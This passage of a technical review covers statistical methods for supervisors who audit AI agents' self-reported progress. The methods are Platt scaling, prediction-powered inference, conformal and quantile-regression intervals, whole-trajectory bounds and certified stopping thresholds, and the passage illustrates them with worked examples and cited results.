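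A separate correction at each checkpoint would bring Claude's average forecast to its true success rate of 27% and remove the misleading downward trend, but it wouldn't help the supervisor find the failing runs.

### Why removing bias doesn't add information

A corrected report is a function of the original report, so it can't contain any information about the task that the original didn't. For example, Platt scaling with a positive a keeps forecasts in the same order, so it can't change AUROC. Shen proves the equivalent result for decisions. If a supervisor can select a group of cases with a threshold on the corrected forecast, she can select the same group with some threshold on the original.

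Isotonic regression can lose information because it can give different reports the same value. In Shen's experiments on question answering, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3. *Pinocchio* (2026), which tests fast uncertainty estimates for language models, also found that with 100 labelled examples, isotonic regression introduced ties, while Platt scaling preserved the AUROC and reduced ECE.

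In the earlier example, subtracting 0.20 cut the intervals' half-width from 0.28 to 0.09 without making the reports more informative. Anyone who knew about the bias could already use them to determine true progress to within 0.10 either way. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance of the errors, and the correction reduced it from 0.0433 to 0.0033 by removing the squared bias, while the variance stayed the same. In the example with two opposite biases, the intervals narrowed only when the team supplied the missing information, which was the type of task.

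Calibrated numbers are still useful because they let a supervisor set a threshold that matches the actual chance of success. If she accepts only patches with at least a 90% forecast chance of working, an overconfident agent's raw forecasts will lead her to accept many broken ones. After Platt scaling, there may be no forecasts that reach 90%, and she would have to check every patch herself. In Shen's results, Platt scaling improved calibration in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and task, but only three of the 22 could be certified, with 95% confidence, to answer some of the questions alone with an error rate of at most 20%.

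### Recalibrating the household agents

Yang and colleagues tried a similar correction on the agents in simulated homes. For each model and type of report, they fitted Platt scaling with a slope that could not be negative. They tested it with five-fold cross-validation, keeping all the reports from one task in the same fold. The table shows their results for the lists of requirements met so far.

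| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.162 | 0.074 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.93 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.070 | 0.044 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.116 | 0.093 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.160 | 0.037 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.228 | 0.065 | 0.85 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.090 | 0.065 | 0.71 |

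After correction, ECE fell for every model and every type of report. Gemini then had the lowest ECE of the eight models, although its confidence was the worst at separating right lists from wrong ones. A team that chose a model by its corrected ECE would therefore pick Gemini, whose confidence is the least useful for deciding which reports to check.

Gemini's reports on its last action are a more extreme case. Their ECE fell from 0.204 to 0.0003, but their AUROC was 0.53, close to chance. The correction had compressed all the confidence scores into a single bin near the average accuracy. With all the scores in one bin, the rotation also makes a tiny ECE almost automatic, because each case helps to fit four of the five corrections, so the average corrected score over all the parts nearly equals the overall accuracy.

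This test corrected only the agents' confidence in their lists, not the lists themselves, so recalibration did not reduce the agents' late overestimates of 10.6 to 22.0 points. Reducing them would require converting the lists to fractions and applying one of the corrections for fractions, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

### Estimating average progress from a few audits

Sometimes the goal is to estimate overall progress across many runs. A company with 2,000 agents may want to know how much of the total work is done, but be able to measure true progress in only 50 more runs. Averaging the 2,000 reports requires no extra measurement but includes their bias. The 50 measurements avoid that bias, but they are too few to give a precise average.

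Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average of the many predictions and subtract the average error found in the measured cases. For progress reports, with N unaudited runs and n audited ones, the estimate is

(average of the N reports) − (average of ĉ − c over the n audited runs),

and its 95% interval extends on either side by

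1.96 × √( Var(ĉ − c)/n + Var(ĉ)/N ).

Suppose the 2,000 reports average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the errors in the 50 audited runs average +0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Subtracting the average error from the average report gives an estimate of 0.55, with a margin of 0.04. If true progress has a standard deviation of 0.28, the 50 audits alone would give a margin of 0.08, and it would take about 163 audits to match the smaller margin without the reports. The raw reports alone would give 0.70 with a margin of 0.01, but that estimate is too high by about 0.15.

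This is the same calculation as subtracting the mean error from every report and then averaging. Opposite biases on different tasks can cancel in the average, as when half the reports are 0.20 too high and half are 0.20 too low, though the interval is wider because the errors vary more. The estimate describes only the average, so it can't be used to judge the accuracy of any particular run's report.

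If the reports are poor, including them can make the estimate less precise than the audits alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this with a weight λ:

(average true progress in the audited runs) + λ × (average report in the unaudited runs − average report in the audited runs).

Setting λ = 0 leaves the reports out of the estimate, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. The best choice is λ = Cov(c, ĉ) / ((1 + n/N) Var(ĉ)), which is about 0.92 in the example.

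According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), with the best weight and many unaudited runs, the number of audits needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between reports and true progress. A raw R² gives a cautious estimate of this reduction. If a company's agents reported progress as accurately as GPT-oss-120b did on SeekerGym's Wikipedia collections, where R² was 0.43, the company would need about 43% fewer audits.

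The proof in *PPI++* that the weighted method always improves on the audits alone assumes a large number of audits. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with few audits, the method can do worse. The team has to estimate λ from the same audits, and errors in λ can reduce precision more than the reports improve it. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between reports and truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of audits. This threshold is 0.35 with ten audits and 0.14 with 50. Using the same audits to choose λ and compute the estimate also tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the audits in half and using each half to choose λ for the other avoids this, but raises the required correlation to 0.58 with ten audits and 0.21 with 50.

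All of these versions need the audited runs to be a random sample. If the company audits the runs that look most suspicious, it will probably find larger overestimates than usual, and subtracting their average from all 2,000 reports would make the estimated total too low.

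## How can intervals be narrowed without losing coverage?

Correcting a predictable bias recenters the intervals, but the basic conformal procedure still gives every report the same half-width. Most calibration sets mix easy and hard cases, so that half-width is too large for the easy cases and too small for the hard ones. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) treats this as the method's main defect.

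Suppose a third of an agent's reports come early in a run, a third in the middle and a third late. Early errors are spread evenly from −0.10 to +0.10, and middle errors from −0.40 to +0.40. Late in the run, the agent always overestimates its progress, by 0 to 0.20. With a large calibration set and a target of 90%, the interval's half-width is 0.28. The interval covers all of the early and late reports but only 70% of the middle ones, where errors are largest, so average coverage is 90%. The supervisor also gets an interval 0.56 wide around early reports, even though they are never off by more than 0.10.

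Three remedies let the interval width vary. All keep the coverage guarantee, because the rank argument works for any score the team fixes before looking at the calibration errors. None seems to have been tried on progress reports, so the evidence below comes from other kinds of estimate.

### Dividing errors by expected difficulty

The first remedy changes the nonconformity score to

|c − ĉ| / u,

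where u is a difficulty estimate, a positive number that should be larger when the report is likely to be further off. The interval for a new report is then ĉ ± q̂u.

In the example, the team could set u to the largest error it saw at each stage in older runs, which gives 0.10, 0.40 and 0.20. An early error of 0.05 and a middle error of 0.20 then both score 0.5. The scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at every stage, so q̂ is 0.9 and the half-widths are 0.09, 0.36 and 0.18. The average width falls from 0.56 to 0.42, and each stage has 90% coverage.

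Only the ratios between the difficulty estimates matter, since doubling all of them halves q̂ and leaves the intervals unchanged. But wrong ratios can make the intervals much worse. If the team swapped the early and middle values, q̂ would be 2.8 and the half-widths would be 1.12, 0.28 and 0.56. Average coverage would still be 90%, but the middle reports would be covered no better than before. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the intervals are useful only if the scores rank cases by the size of the model's error.

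A small statistical model can estimate difficulty by predicting the size of the error. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) divides each score by an estimate of its upper quantile for that input. *SCALES* (2026), which describes a system for evaluating language models, divides errors by their predicted size. Its intervals grew steadily wider when 20%, 40% and 60% of the input features were corrupted. Intervals should widen for unfamiliar inputs, but this result doesn't establish that they were wide enough.

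The log of a run may also help set the width of an interval, since it already records how many times the agent searched. In *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents searched news articles before forecasting a number. Their intervals contained the answer about 86% of the time after one round of searching and 65% after five, probably because agents search longer on harder questions.

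This remedy needs little data. All the cases share one q̂, so the minimum for a 90% target is still nine calibration cases. The team also needs separate cases to fit u, but a couple of dozen may be enough if u takes only two or three values.

### Adjusting a lower and an upper estimate

Dividing by difficulty still produces a symmetric interval. In the example, true progress never exceeds reported progress late in the run, so the upper half of each late interval adds width without adding coverage.

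Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) estimates the two ends separately. The team first fits a lower estimate t₁, which true progress should fall below in 5% of similar cases, and an upper estimate t₂, which it should exceed in 5%. "Similar" can mean a similar report at a similar stage. Ordinary regression finds an average by minimising squared error, whereas quantile regression minimises a lopsided penalty. For the quantile γ, the penalty for an estimate t is

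γ(c − t) if c is above t, and (1 − γ)(t − c) if it is below.

With γ = 0.05, the penalty for a true value below the estimate is 19 times the penalty for one the same distance above it. The average penalty is therefore smallest when only about 5% of true values fall below the estimate.

The fitted estimates may be wrong, so the team corrects them on a calibration set. The score is

max(t₁ − c, c − t₂),

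which is positive when the truth lies outside the two estimates and negative when it lies inside. The final interval runs from t₁ − q̂ to t₂ + q̂. If the estimates were too cautious, q̂ is negative and the interval shrinks.

Take a late report of 0.80, for which true progress is somewhere between 0.60 and 0.80. Suppose the fitted estimates are 0.65 and 0.75, and that the estimates for the other stages are also 0.04 too narrow at each end. Then q̂ is 0.04 and the interval runs from 0.61 to 0.79. Its width is 0.18, half that of the symmetric interval. (Subtracting the average late bias of 0.10 first would let the other methods match this.)

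Romano and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data in which the size of the errors varied. Intervals with a fixed half-width averaged 2.91 units wide. Dividing by a difficulty estimate reduced the average to 2.86, while CQR reduced it to 1.99. All three had coverage of about 91%. CQR also gave shorter intervals than its competitors across eleven real datasets. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (2019) proves that if the quantile estimates converge to the truth as data accumulate, CQR approaches the narrowest intervals that have the right coverage for each kind of case. Fixed-width intervals generally don't when the size of the errors varies.

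A team with a hundred measured runs is a long way from that limit. Only about five of a hundred cases lie below the 5% line, so each estimate depends on a handful of unusual runs. The team also needs further runs for calibration, because Romano and colleagues found that intervals built from a neural network's uncalibrated quantile estimates can cover far fewer cases than their target. Their paper also gives a version that calibrates each end of the interval separately. Like the paired bounds described earlier, this version needs at least 19 calibration cases at a 90% target.

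### Calibrating each stage separately

The third remedy is to give each group of reports its own half-width, as suggested earlier for bug fixes and migrations. In the example, the early, middle and late half-widths would be 0.09, 0.36 and 0.18, the same as with a perfect difficulty estimate. This method needs no difficulty estimate, and its 90% guarantee applies within each stage, whereas dividing by u guarantees 90% coverage only on average across all reports.

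| Method | Early width | Middle width | Late width | Average width | Coverage, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half-width | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 70% |
| Errors divided by difficulty | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 90% |
| Separate half-widths | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 90% |
| CQR | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 90% |

These widths are before cutting to the range from 0 to 1, and they assume plenty of data and good estimates.

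If each group needs at least nine cases, three stages need at least 27, and three stages crossed with four task types need at least 108. Small groups also make long-run coverage less predictable. Splitting 99 cases into three groups of 33 raises the standard deviation of coverage from 3.0 percentage points to 4.8. Splitting by stage requires fewer runs than splitting by task type, because a single run can supply an early, a middle and a late report. Each stage's calibration set still contains only one report per run, so 99 runs with true progress measured at all three points give 99 cases per stage.

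Separate calibration can also make the intervals wider on average. Suppose 90% of tasks are bug fixes, with error sizes spread evenly from 0 to 0.10, and 10% are migrations, with error sizes spread evenly from 0 to 1. A single half-width of 0.099 reaches 90% coverage overall by covering 99% of the bug fixes and about 10% of the migrations. Separate calibration gives half-widths of 0.09 and 0.90, which average 0.171, because the intervals must now cover 90% of the migrations.

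### Can the agent's own interval measure the difficulty?

A supervisor could ask an agent for a range as well as a fraction. The width of the range could serve as u, or its ends could replace the fitted estimates in CQR. Either way, the team would need no extra cases for fitting. Researchers have tried both in two studies of general numerical questions, but neither study covers progress reports.

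Epstein and colleagues applied conformalized quantile regression (CQR) to language models' 99% intervals on order-of-magnitude questions (the FermiEval benchmark, October 2025), using the ends of the models' stated ranges in place of fitted estimates. Coverage was about 65% before the correction and rose after it. They didn't compare the result with intervals of a fixed half-width around a single best guess, so it isn't clear how much the stated ranges contributed.

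They also suggest that the overconfidence arises because a model considers only a random subset of the plausible answers each time it responds. If so, asking many times and combining the outlying answers would recover the full range, but they did not test repeated sampling because of its cost.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate 400 statistics about personality, health and jobs, with a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. They then divided each error by the stated width of its interval and calibrated separately for every combination of model, effort and dataset. Coverage rose to near 95% for most combinations.

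The correction was large, with q̂ typically between 2 and 5. The paper describes this as expanding the intervals two to five times, but its formula adds q̂ full widths on *each* side of the estimate, so the final intervals were 4 to 10 times as wide as the stated ones. If an agent reported progress of 0.50 with a range of 0.45 to 0.55, a q̂ of 3 would widen the range to 0.20 to 0.80, and a q̂ of 5 would widen it to the whole scale, 0 to 1. The paper also recommends at least 15 calibration cases per group, but a 95% target requires 19.

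Stated ranges can be far too narrow and still be a good guide to difficulty, as long as they are wider where the errors are larger. *QuantSightBench* provides some evidence of this. Eleven models gave 90% intervals for 1,000 questions about future events. Coverage was better than in the other two studies but still below 90%, ranging from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the models gave wider intervals when their estimates were further off, though some did so much more reliably than others. Part of that pattern may be an artefact, because Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the width and the error by the true value, which makes both larger when the answer is unexpectedly small.

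The studies' results differ on whether more reasoning effort improves coverage. Across the models in the Bayesian elicitation study, more effort produced relatively wider intervals but no significant change in coverage. That result is harder to interpret because DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 88.8% of the questions at low effort but answered them all at high effort. In *QuantSightBench*, going from low to high effort raised coverage from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 and by two or three points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1's coverage was highest at medium effort, at 78%. Extra reasoning didn't bring any model in either study to its target coverage, so it can't replace calibration.

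The wording of the request also affects coverage. When Qin and Andriushchenko left the 90% level out of the prompt, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%. In *BAGEN*, the closest of these studies to progress reporting, agents gave ranges for the budget they still needed. Lin and colleagues asked for ranges as tight as possible and named no confidence level, so their results don't measure overconfidence against a stated level. The ranges contained the true cost in 0% to 50% of cases, depending on the model and task. In all 20 combinations of model and task, agents underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. For errors like these, calibrating the two ends of the range separately would mainly extend the upper end.

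A team that uses stated ranges also has to choose between adding q̂ to them and multiplying them by it. If an agent's ranges are 0.02 wide for easy reports and 0.10 wide for hard ones, adding 0.30 at each end gives widths of 0.62 and 0.70, which removes most of the information about difficulty. Multiplying by six gives widths of 0.12 and 0.60, which keeps the ratio. But multiplication fails if the agent states a range of zero width, because the range stays at zero width and can't cover any error. Adding a small constant to every stated width before multiplying avoids this.

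### Reports in coarse steps

Many agents report progress in steps such as 25%, 50% and 75%, which limits how narrow the intervals can be. Even an agent that knew its exact progress would have errors of up to 0.125 if it rounded to the nearest quarter. If true progress were spread evenly over the scale, the half-width of a 90% interval would be about 0.11.

Coarse reports, however, make the idea behind CQR easy to apply. If an agent reports only five different values, the team can group past cases by reported value and find the range of true progress in each group. Setting the two ends of each range separately takes at least 19 cases per value.

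The ends of an interval can also be rounded inwards without losing coverage if the true value can only fall on fixed steps, such as whole numbers. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, put conformal intervals around the ratings that language models give to texts. If ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, no rating can equal either end of an interval from 2.2 to 3.9. Their boundary adjustment can round both ends inwards, which leaves only the rating 3, or outwards, which gives 2 to 4. They prove that rounding inwards preserves the coverage guarantee, because the parts it removes contain no possible rating.

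Rounding a progress interval inwards is safe only when true progress moves in the same steps as the reports. If a task has four equally weighted requirements, an interval from 0.20 to 0.80 can shrink to 0.25 to 0.75 without losing coverage. If only the reports move in steps, true progress might be 0.22, and the shorter interval would miss it. A search for 46 passages also has steps, but they are so small that rounding inwards would narrow the interval by less than 0.05 in total.

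Rounding the ends of an interval outwards to the nearest possible ratings never lowers coverage. In one experiment by Sheng and colleagues, many of the missed ratings lay just outside an interval, and rounding outwards raised coverage from 86.4% to 90.5% but widened the intervals only slightly.

Coverage in that experiment started below its 90% target, and on reasoning datasets of about 200 examples, several methods started between 69% and 85%. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the datasets were too small, but a small calibration set makes coverage vary between draws without lowering its average, and these figures are averages over 30 random splits. Some other condition must have failed, perhaps because the methods fitted their estimates and calibrated them on the same examples. Rounding outwards raises the measured coverage without correcting that kind of problem.

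### Comparing intervals by width and coverage

The interval score used earlier for SeekerGym and *TokenCast* is also called the Winkler score, after Robert Winkler, who published it in 1972. It is the interval's width plus 2/α times the distance by which the interval misses the true value, if it does, and lower is better. At α = 0.1, if true progress is 0.8, an interval from 0.4 to 0.7 scores 0.3 + 20 × 0.1 = 2.3. A wider interval from 0.2 to 0.9 scores only 0.7, its width, because it contains the true value.

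Because of the factor 2/α, a model can't improve its expected score by giving an interval that differs from its actual estimate. Raising the lower end by 0.01 reduces the width by 0.01 but adds a penalty of 0.20 whenever the truth is below it, so it helps only if that happens less than 5% of the time. The same holds at the upper end, so the best interval leaves a 5% chance of a miss on each side. *BAGEN*'s score doesn't have this property, because it treats a near miss the same as a distant one. If the number of tokens remaining is equally likely to be anything from 500 to 1,500, the best range under that score runs from about 960 to 1,500 and contains the truth only 54% of the time. Lin and colleagues trained a small model with a reward of this kind, which may partly explain why its coverage rose no higher than 47%.

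Lin and colleagues instead trained the small model on example ranges that extended 1,000 tokens on either side of the true value. Its coverage was then around 90% or more, but the example ranges were 2,000 tokens wide in a task with a total budget of only 2,500.

The interval score can't replace separate figures for width and coverage. Epstein and colleagues built intervals from the probabilities that GPT-4o mini assigned to each possible answer. At a 90% target, coverage rose from 63% to 85%, but the average score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3. The score doesn't show whether the new intervals were too wide or the remaining misses were further off. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude from Claude Sonnet 4.5's poor score and 68% coverage that its intervals were wide and still missed, but narrow intervals with a few distant misses could score just as badly.

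In the three-stage example, all three methods have 90% coverage overall, but their average interval scores are 0.68 for the single half-width, 0.44 for separate half-widths and 0.38 for CQR. The single half-width scores 0.92 in the middle stage and 0.56 in the other two, so reporting width, coverage and score for each stage would also show where its intervals fail.

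## Does the guarantee hold if an agent stops on its own report?

The guarantee does not hold with the half-widths described so far. They come from one report per run, made at a time fixed in advance, whereas an agent that stops on its own report makes many reports and stops at the first one that is high enough.

Each extra check adds another chance that an interval misses the true progress. Suppose a supervisor checks ten times, and each interval has an independent 10% chance of a miss. The chance of at least one miss is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Errors within a real run tend to be similar, which usually makes the figure lower. It would be 10% if the same tenth of runs had a miss at every check and the rest had none. But it could also be 100% with 90% coverage at each check, if every run had exactly one miss and those misses were spread evenly across the ten checks.

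Stopping on a high report also selects for overestimates. For example, suppose an agent's true progress is stuck at 0.60, and its reports have errors spread evenly between −0.20 and +0.20 and independent from one check to the next. The 90% lower bound is then the report minus 0.16. If the user wants at least 0.62 of the work done, the agent stops when it reports 0.78 or more, because the lower bound then reaches 0.62. The chance of this is 5% at each check and 40% over ten checks. Every such stop is premature, even though the bound is right 90% of the time at any check chosen beforehand.

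The same thing happens in legal document review, where a team must find most of the relevant documents in a large collection. A common method is to set aside a random sample of relevant documents and stop as soon as the review has found the target share of that sample. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, prove that the share found in the whole collection then falls below the target on average. With a target of 50% and a sample of ten, the review stops at the fifth sampled document, when it has found on average only 5/11, or 45%, of the relevant documents. The estimate is unbiased at a moment fixed in advance, so the shortfall comes entirely from the choice of when to stop. If an agent also tended to overestimate its progress, that bias would add to the shortfall.

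### Treating a whole run as one case

The repair is to calibrate on the worst moment of each run:

1. Let each calibration run continue to the end of its budget, and measure true progress at every checkpoint.
2. Score the whole trajectory by its largest overestimate, S = maxₜ (ĉₜ − cₜ).
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as q̂, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before.
4. At every checkpoint of a new run, use the lower bound Lₜ = ĉₜ − q̂, or 0 if that is negative.

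For example, if true progress is 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.80 at four checkpoints and the agent reports 0.30, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85, the overestimates are 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The trajectory's score is 0.20.

In a new run, the bound is right at every checkpoint whenever the run's largest overestimate is no larger than q̂. If the runs are exchangeable, so are their scores, and the usual rank argument gives

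P(cₜ ≥ Lₜ at every checkpoint t) ≥ 1 − α.

*Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) uses this proof for the problem of tracking a changing state. Now let τ be the checkpoint at which the agent stops. If the bound is wrong at τ, it is wrong at some checkpoint, so

P(c_τ < L_τ) ≤ P(cₜ < Lₜ for some t) ≤ α.

This step does not depend on how anyone chose τ, so the agent can stop on its own report, or the supervisor can stop it because she has lost patience. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) points out that such a guarantee also covers moments picked afterwards, so she can later ask how much was done halfway through.

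To be safe under every possible stopping rule, the bound has to hold at all checkpoints at once. One possible rule stops at the first checkpoint where the bound is wrong, so its error rate equals the chance of a miss anywhere in the run. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes this argument for a different kind of interval. No real supervisor could follow this rule, since she would have to know the true progress, but a rule that stops on high reports is also more likely to stop where the bound is wrong.

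### What the repair costs

A simpler fix is to divide α by the number of checks. With ten checks and α = 0.1, each check gets its own bound with a miss rate of 1%, so the chance of a miss at any check is at most 10 × 1% = 10%. But a 1% miss rate requires at least 99 calibration trajectories, compared with nine for the whole-trajectory score. Even with 99, the bound at each check depends on the largest error seen there.

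Dividing α also makes the margin larger than necessary when errors within a run are similar. The table gives the amount to subtract from each report to get a 90% lower bound. It assumes ten checks, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.20, and plenty of calibration data.

| Errors within a run | One fixed check | Whole-trajectory score | α divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
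| Independent | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Identical at every check | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

If an agent's errors are independent from one check to the next, the two repairs widen the margin by almost the same amount. If the error stays constant during a run, so that a report that starts 0.10 too high stays 0.10 too high, the whole-trajectory score needs no extra margin for repeated checks. Real agents are probably somewhere in between, but nobody seems to have published whole-trajectory scores for progress reports.

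Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, found a similar increase in interval width for online experiments, where companies watch the results as visitors arrive. Their intervals for an average stay valid at all times and are less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over a very large range of sample sizes. These intervals narrow as data accumulate, but the fifth report in an agent's run may be no more accurate than the first.

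A single q̂ for the whole run has the same weakness as a single half-width for all stages. The team can fix this the same way, by dividing each overestimate by uₜ, a difficulty estimate for that checkpoint, before taking the maximum. The bound is then ĉₜ − q̂uₜ.

The calibration runs also have to match the new ones in how often the agent reports and how long it may continue. A team that calibrates with ten checks and then asks for a report every minute gives the agent more chances to overestimate than it had during calibration. Runs that someone halted early are also a problem, because their worst overestimate might have come later. The artificial collections that Kim and colleagues used can't supply a run's worst overestimate, since each collection is a single state and not part of a run.

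If the stopping rule is fixed in advance, the team can calibrate the score at the stopping time itself, as *Active Spiking Perception* (2026) does for recognising three-dimensional objects. For progress reports, the team might apply the rule "stop at the first report of 0.90 or more, or at the last checkpoint" to each calibration run and record only the overestimate at the stop. This takes one measurement of true progress per run instead of ten. The bound holds only for that rule, so changing 0.90 to 0.85 means calibrating again. This method also can't be applied directly to a rule that stops when ĉ − q̂ is high enough, because q̂ and the stopping point then depend on each other.

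### Can an earlier bound be carried forward?

Suppose the lower bounds at three successive checks are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.38. If progress cannot be undone, the supervisor can keep 0.45 as the bound at the third check, because work done by the second check is still done at the third. When all the bounds in a run hold, their running maximum is also a valid lower bound, so the 90% guarantee applies to it without extra calibration.

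Calibrating over the whole trajectory is essential here. If each bound were valid only at a single fixed check, the running maximum would tend to be the bound from the worst overestimate.

The running maximum of the bound helps when a run ends for a reason other than the bound reaching its threshold, such as an exhausted budget, and the last report is low. It doesn't make an agent stop any sooner, since the bound first reaches the threshold at the same step with or without the maximum.

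When progress can be undone, the running maximum can fail even if every bound is right. An agent in a simulated home might have met three of its four requirements when the bound was 0.60, and then dropped the object it was carrying, so that only two were still met. True progress is now 0.50, but the running maximum is still 0.60. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) gives the same warning about combining successive intervals for a quantity that drifts.

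A team can still get a valid bound from the highest report so far if its calibration accounts for lost progress. It replaces each report with the highest so far, in both the calibration runs and the new run, and scores each trajectory by the largest amount by which that number exceeds *current* progress. Runs that lose progress then have large scores, which raises q̂. If such runs are common, the latest report will probably give a better bound.

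An upper bound on earlier progress isn't an upper bound on later progress, even in a search where nothing is ever lost. If at most 40% was done an hour ago, any amount could be done by now.

### Choosing the stopping threshold directly

A supervisor may not need a bound at every checkpoint if she only wants an agent that rarely stops too soon. She can instead choose λ, the reported progress at which the agent stops, based on the error rate on past runs. A run's loss is 1 if the agent stops with less than the required share of the task done, and 0 otherwise.

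Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the conformal method from misses to losses of any size. For a loss that is never larger than B, the method picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration run i. The added B treats the new run as if it will have the worst possible loss. With 99 runs and a target of 10%, the threshold can be as low as the calibration data allow with at most nine premature stops.

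The loss can also measure how far short the agent stops. If the user needs 80% and the agent stops at 70%, the loss is 0.10, and it cannot exceed 0.80. To keep the average shortfall within 0.02, the shortfalls over 99 calibration runs must add up to no more than 1.2. This loss would suit a user who considers stopping at 78% a much smaller mistake than stopping at 20%.

The proof requires that raising λ never increases the loss on any run. This holds for a search in which found passages stay found, because a stricter threshold can only make the agent stop later, with at least as many passages found. It can fail when the agent can lose completed work. A threshold of 0.80 might stop an agent with 85% of the task done, while a threshold of 0.90 lets it continue, lose some of that work, and stop with 60% done. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the expected loss can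 come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

One correction is to replace each run's loss at λ with its largest loss at λ or any stricter threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with correcting only the average loss over all runs. Correcting the average is less cautious, but its guarantee holds only as the number of runs grows without limit. The problem also occurs in practice: *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) let language models finish their computation early and found that, for many of its models and datasets, the risk did not always move in one direction as the threshold changed.

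That paper therefore used Learn then Test, a method that works for any loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to reject, namely that its long-run error rate is above α. If a threshold led to k premature stops in n independent runs, its p-value is the chance of seeing k or fewer when the true rate is exactly α. Invented results for 200 runs and a target of 10% might look like this:

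| Stop when the report reaches | Premature stops | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 | under 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 7 | under 0.001 |
| 0.85 | 12 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 15 | 0.14 |

The team tests the thresholds from strictest to loosest and stops at the first p-value above 0.05, so it would choose 0.85. The 0.80 threshold fails the test even though only 7.5% of runs at that threshold stopped too soon, because 200 runs are too few to rule out a true rate above 10%.

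Testing many thresholds this way needs no further correction, as long as the team fixes the order before looking at the data. An unsafe threshold can be certified only if the first unsafe one tested passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the particular threshold it chose is safe. By contrast, conformal risk control, like the basic conformal interval, meets its target only on average over calibration sets.

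### Does the report beat a fixed budget?

Most published tests of these methods concern the related decision of when a model should stop reasoning and answer, which doesn't involve a progress report. *Thought calibration* (2025) applied Learn then Test to the model's internal signals that predict whether more reasoning will change anything. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) added a second threshold, which makes the model give up if its confidence isn't rising fast enough, and controlled the error of giving up on a question it would have solved.

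*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) offers the most useful comparison for deciding whether to stop on a self-report. Dong, Qin and Shah interrupted four open-weight reasoning models at up to 14 points and asked for a provisional answer each time. They then compared two stopping rules. One used a small statistical model to decide whether to stop, based on features such as the reasoning model's confidence and whether its answer had changed. The other cut off every question after the same number of tokens. They used Learn then Test to certify, with 95% confidence, that each rule lost at most 5% of all questions, where a lost question is one the model would have got right by reasoning to the end.

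A stable answer can be wrong. In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B was asked for a person's age in ten years and answered 99 both before any reasoning and after 128 tokens. A rule that stopped when two answers agreed would have returned 99, but the model reached the correct answer, 109, after 512 tokens.

Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the learned rule saved an average of 22.7% of tokens, compared with 20.5% for the fixed cut-off. It saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the cut-off on mathematics problems with the two Qwen3 models, but 4 to 14 points less on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Rules based on a single signal did worse than the fixed cut-off in 13 of the 15 combinations. An agent's progress report is also a single signal, so a team should certify a fixed budget at the same error rate before concluding that stopping on the report saves anything.

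### Errors among the runs that stop

All these guarantees count errors over all tasks, including those on which the agent never stops early. Suppose an agent stops early on 20 of 100 tasks, and 10 of those stops are premature. The error rate over all tasks is 10%, which meets the target, but when the agent stops early, there is only a 50% chance that it has done enough of the work. The whole-trajectory bound has the same limitation, because its misses can be concentrated in the few runs in which the agent reports high progress.

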